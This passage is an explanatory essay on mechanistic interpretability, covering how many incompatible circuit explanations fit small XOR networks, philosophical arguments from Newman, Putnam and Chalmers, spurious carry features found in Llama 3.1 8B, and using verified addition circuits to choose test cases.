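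The network had only two hidden layers of three units, so the researchers could search it exhaustively. They found 85 parts of the network that still computed XOR perfectly on their own. On average, there were about 536 consistent ways to assign logical steps to the units in each part. In a separate search, they tested two candidate algorithms and found 159 ways to map them onto the network that passed every interchange intervention, including at least one for each algorithm.

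Many of the interpretations differ on which steps the network performs or where it performs them. They aren't just isomorphic copies, because Méloux and colleagues did not count relabellings that only swapped 0 and 1 as separate interpretations.

XOR has only four possible pairs of inputs, so an explanation can easily fit by chance. An adder with thousands of possible inputs would give more opportunities to refute a wrong explanation, but a larger network also has more places where one could fit. When Méloux and colleagues increased the hidden layers from two units to five, the median number of interpretations rose from 38 to 910,000. Training a network to compute up to four logical functions at once reduced the number, perhaps because less of the network was unused. The researchers acknowledge that these are toy networks, but they think anyone who expects the problem to disappear in larger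 ones should show why.

Méloux and colleagues note that several explanations of a network may serve equally well if the aim is to predict or control it. A bank can ignore the differences between them if they all predict the right answer to every sum. But the differences matter to someone who wants to know whether the network really carries, because one explanation may include a carry and another may not.

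### Newman, Putnam and Chalmers

Philosophers have faced a more extreme version of this problem. In *The Analysis of Matter* (1927), Bertrand Russell argued that what we know of the physical world beyond our perceptions is mainly its structure. The mathematician Max Newman objected in 1928 that this would be almost no knowledge at all. Given enough objects, we can always find relations among them that form any structure we like. Saying only that the objects have a certain structure therefore tells us nothing beyond how many there are.

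Newman's objection applies to the claim that a network contains a copy of addition modulo 100. The Push-Through Construction can make such a copy from any hundred different internal states, whatever the network does with them. Unless the claim requires more than this, it means only that the network has at least a hundred states.

Hilary Putnam similarly argued in *Representation and Reality* (1988) that every ordinary physical object implements every finite automaton, a simple machine that moves between a fixed number of states. A rock is in slightly different physical states at noon, a minute later and two minutes later. If we let these states stand for "received 3", "received 4" and "total 7", the rock would have gone through the steps of 3 + 4.

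David Chalmers replied in *Does a Rock Implement Every Finite-State Automaton?* (1996) that an implementation must also make the right transitions in cases that didn't happen. If the rock had "received 5" instead of 3, it would have had to reach "total 9", and nothing about the rock ensures that. An interchange intervention tests a requirement of this kind by putting in the 5 and looking for the 9. Chalmers's requirement also answers Newman's objection in this case, because the network's own causal processes must produce the relation between the states, rather than our defining it afterwards.

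Chalmers recognised that this condition is still too easy to meet if an automaton's states have no internal parts, so he required different parts of the computation to correspond to different parts of the physical system. In an adder, the two numbers would need separate physical states that can vary independently.

### Mappings that do the work

Chalmers's requirement about parts is hard to apply to language models, because a single unit often contributes to several features and a single feature is spread over many units. Researchers therefore use an alignment map, which converts the network's state into a new set of variables. They replace the value of one variable and convert the result back. The difficulty is deciding which maps to allow.

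Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, prove that if any one-to-one map is allowed, any algorithm for a task matches any network that performs it. The proof makes five assumptions:

- There are no more possible inputs than there are whole numbers.
- Different inputs always lead to different states in every layer.
- Every layer has some state that leads to each possible output.
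- The algorithm's steps can fit the order of the network's layers.
- The network gets the task right.

Under these conditions, the state in each layer identifies the input, so a sufficiently complicated map can in effect compute what the algorithm would output after an intervention, then select a state that makes the network give that output. The map does the calculation that the researcher attributes to the network, much as a deviant encoding does.

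Sutter and colleagues also trained multilayer neural networks to serve as such maps. They tried to match untrained language models, with random weights, to an algorithm that identifies who receives something in a sentence. The interventions succeeded 100 per cent of the time, although the models couldn't do the task. A researcher who saw only this score would have wrongly concluded that the models implemented the algorithm.

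However, the success rate was low when the test sentences used names that hadn't appeared in the map's training. The theorem guarantees only that a perfect map exists, and it may not be possible to learn that map from a limited number of examples. Someone who claims to have found an adder should therefore test the map on numbers that weren't used to find it.

Another safeguard is to allow only simple maps. *Programmable Semantic Interventions (2026)* uses only linear ones, because a successful match establishes less when the map is non-linear. In experiments by Sutter and colleagues, linear maps came close to a perfect match only in the fully trained model, and their success roughly followed the model's own progress. A linear map can still capture circles of numbers like those in Llama, since it can pick out the plane in which a circle lies. But it could miss a real mechanism that represents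 numbers in a more complicated way, and Sutter and colleagues found no principled way to choose between this risk and the risk of accepting a match that establishes little.

### A carry that Llama doesn't need

Even with linear maps, researchers can find a mechanism that isn't there. In *Parasite Features*, Sutter, Yao and colleagues (2026) looked for a carry in Llama 3.1 8B. The model correctly answers 27 + 64 = 91, where the schoolbook method carries a 1 from the units. Nothing carries in 18 + 11 = 29. If the model has a separate state for the carry, copying that state from the second sum into the first should change the answer from 91 to 81.

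The researchers could produce this effect reliably with a map that rotated the model's state and then stretched and combined two of the rotated coordinates, but not with one that only rotated it. By the usual standard, this meant they had found the carry in the model's state.

A closer look suggested otherwise. One direction in the model's state separated sums with a carry from sums without one, and a different direction raised or lowered the answer by ten. The map had linked the two, so that a difference along the first caused a change along the second. Removing both directions lowered the model's accuracy on two-digit sums only from 99.1 to 98.8 per cent, while removing random pairs of directions left it at about 99.1 per cent. The direction separating the two kinds of sum could also be made to change the answer by amounts other than ten, which a real carry from the units should never do.

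It is also suspicious that the map worked best at layer 20, two layers after the model does most of its addition. By then, the model no longer needs a carry to compute the total, although its state may still show whether there was one.

Together, these results make it unlikely that the model used this carry, although the small effect of removing the directions isn't conclusive on its own, because networks can sometimes compensate for a missing part. The researchers prove that suitable linear maps exist whenever one direction separates two groups of inputs clearly enough and another controls the output, so false discoveries of this kind may be common. They could even make the gender of a sentence's subject control whether its verb was singular or plural, although gender never affects verb number in English.

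Feucht and colleagues' evidence for addition in layer 18 is stronger because they also tested the mechanism on tasks they hadn't used to find it. They found the circles using ordinary sums, then used them to change answers about months, weekdays and hours. For "What is four months after March?", moving the total from 7 to 6 should change the answer from July to June, and changes like this generally had the expected effect. A map that had merely joined two unrelated directions for sums would be unlikely to work for months as well. Some doubt remains, though, because the changes had to be so large.

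### Using the mechanism to choose the test

Inspection and testing can support each other even when neither is conclusive. Quirke, Neo and Barez (2024), in *Increasing Trust in Language Models through the Reuse of Verified Circuits*, set three conditions for trusting a network with a task. Researchers must understand the algorithm and how the network carries it out, identify and test every kind of rare case, and find at most one error in a million answers.

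Researchers trained a two-layer network to add five-digit numbers, with extra examples of rare carries. According to their analysis, before the network prints the leading digit, it sorts the columns into those that produce a carry on their own, those that only pass one on, and those that do neither, then combines the results. In 44,444 + 55,556, for example, the units column produces a carry and the other four pass it on, so the answer begins with 1.

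To check this account, the researchers replaced the output of each attention head and feed-forward layer, at each position in the text, with its average over many sums. Only 36 of these outputs affected the answers, and they matched these to steps in the algorithm by seeing which sums the network then got wrong. Two earlier accounts of the algorithm had failed such checks, so the experiments could refute a plausible explanation as well as support one. Seven more networks, for numbers of five, six or ten digits, used the same algorithm and were just as accurate.

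A carry that starts in the units column and passes through all the remaining columns occurs in about 1 in 22,000 random sums of two five-digit numbers, but in only about 1 in 2.2 billion sums of two ten-digit numbers. A network that adds ten-digit numbers could therefore meet the required accuracy and still fail on every sum of this kind.

The account of the mechanism allows a much better test. There are 10²⁰ pairs of ten-digit numbers if we allow leading zeros, but only 3¹⁰ = 59,049 ways to assign the three kinds to ten columns. A tester could try several sums for each assignment, and include all 100 pairs of digits in every column. If the network works as described, these tests would cover everything its answer depends on. If the description is wrong, they could miss a fault that depends on some other combination of digits. "Verified" here means supported by experiments, not proved.

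Quirke and colleagues also copied the addition network's weights into larger networks and trained those to subtract as well. The larger networks reused many of the parts for addition, but subtraction needed its own difficult cases, such as those in which borrowing passes through several columns. Some of the larger networks were as accurate as the original, while others made up to ten times as many errors.

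Other mechanisms suggest other sums to test. For instance, the neurons that add in Llama's layer 18 treat 14 and 114 alike, so a tester should check whether the model confuses totals exactly 100 apart. Even a partly correct account of a mechanism can help a tester find errors that random sums would probably miss.
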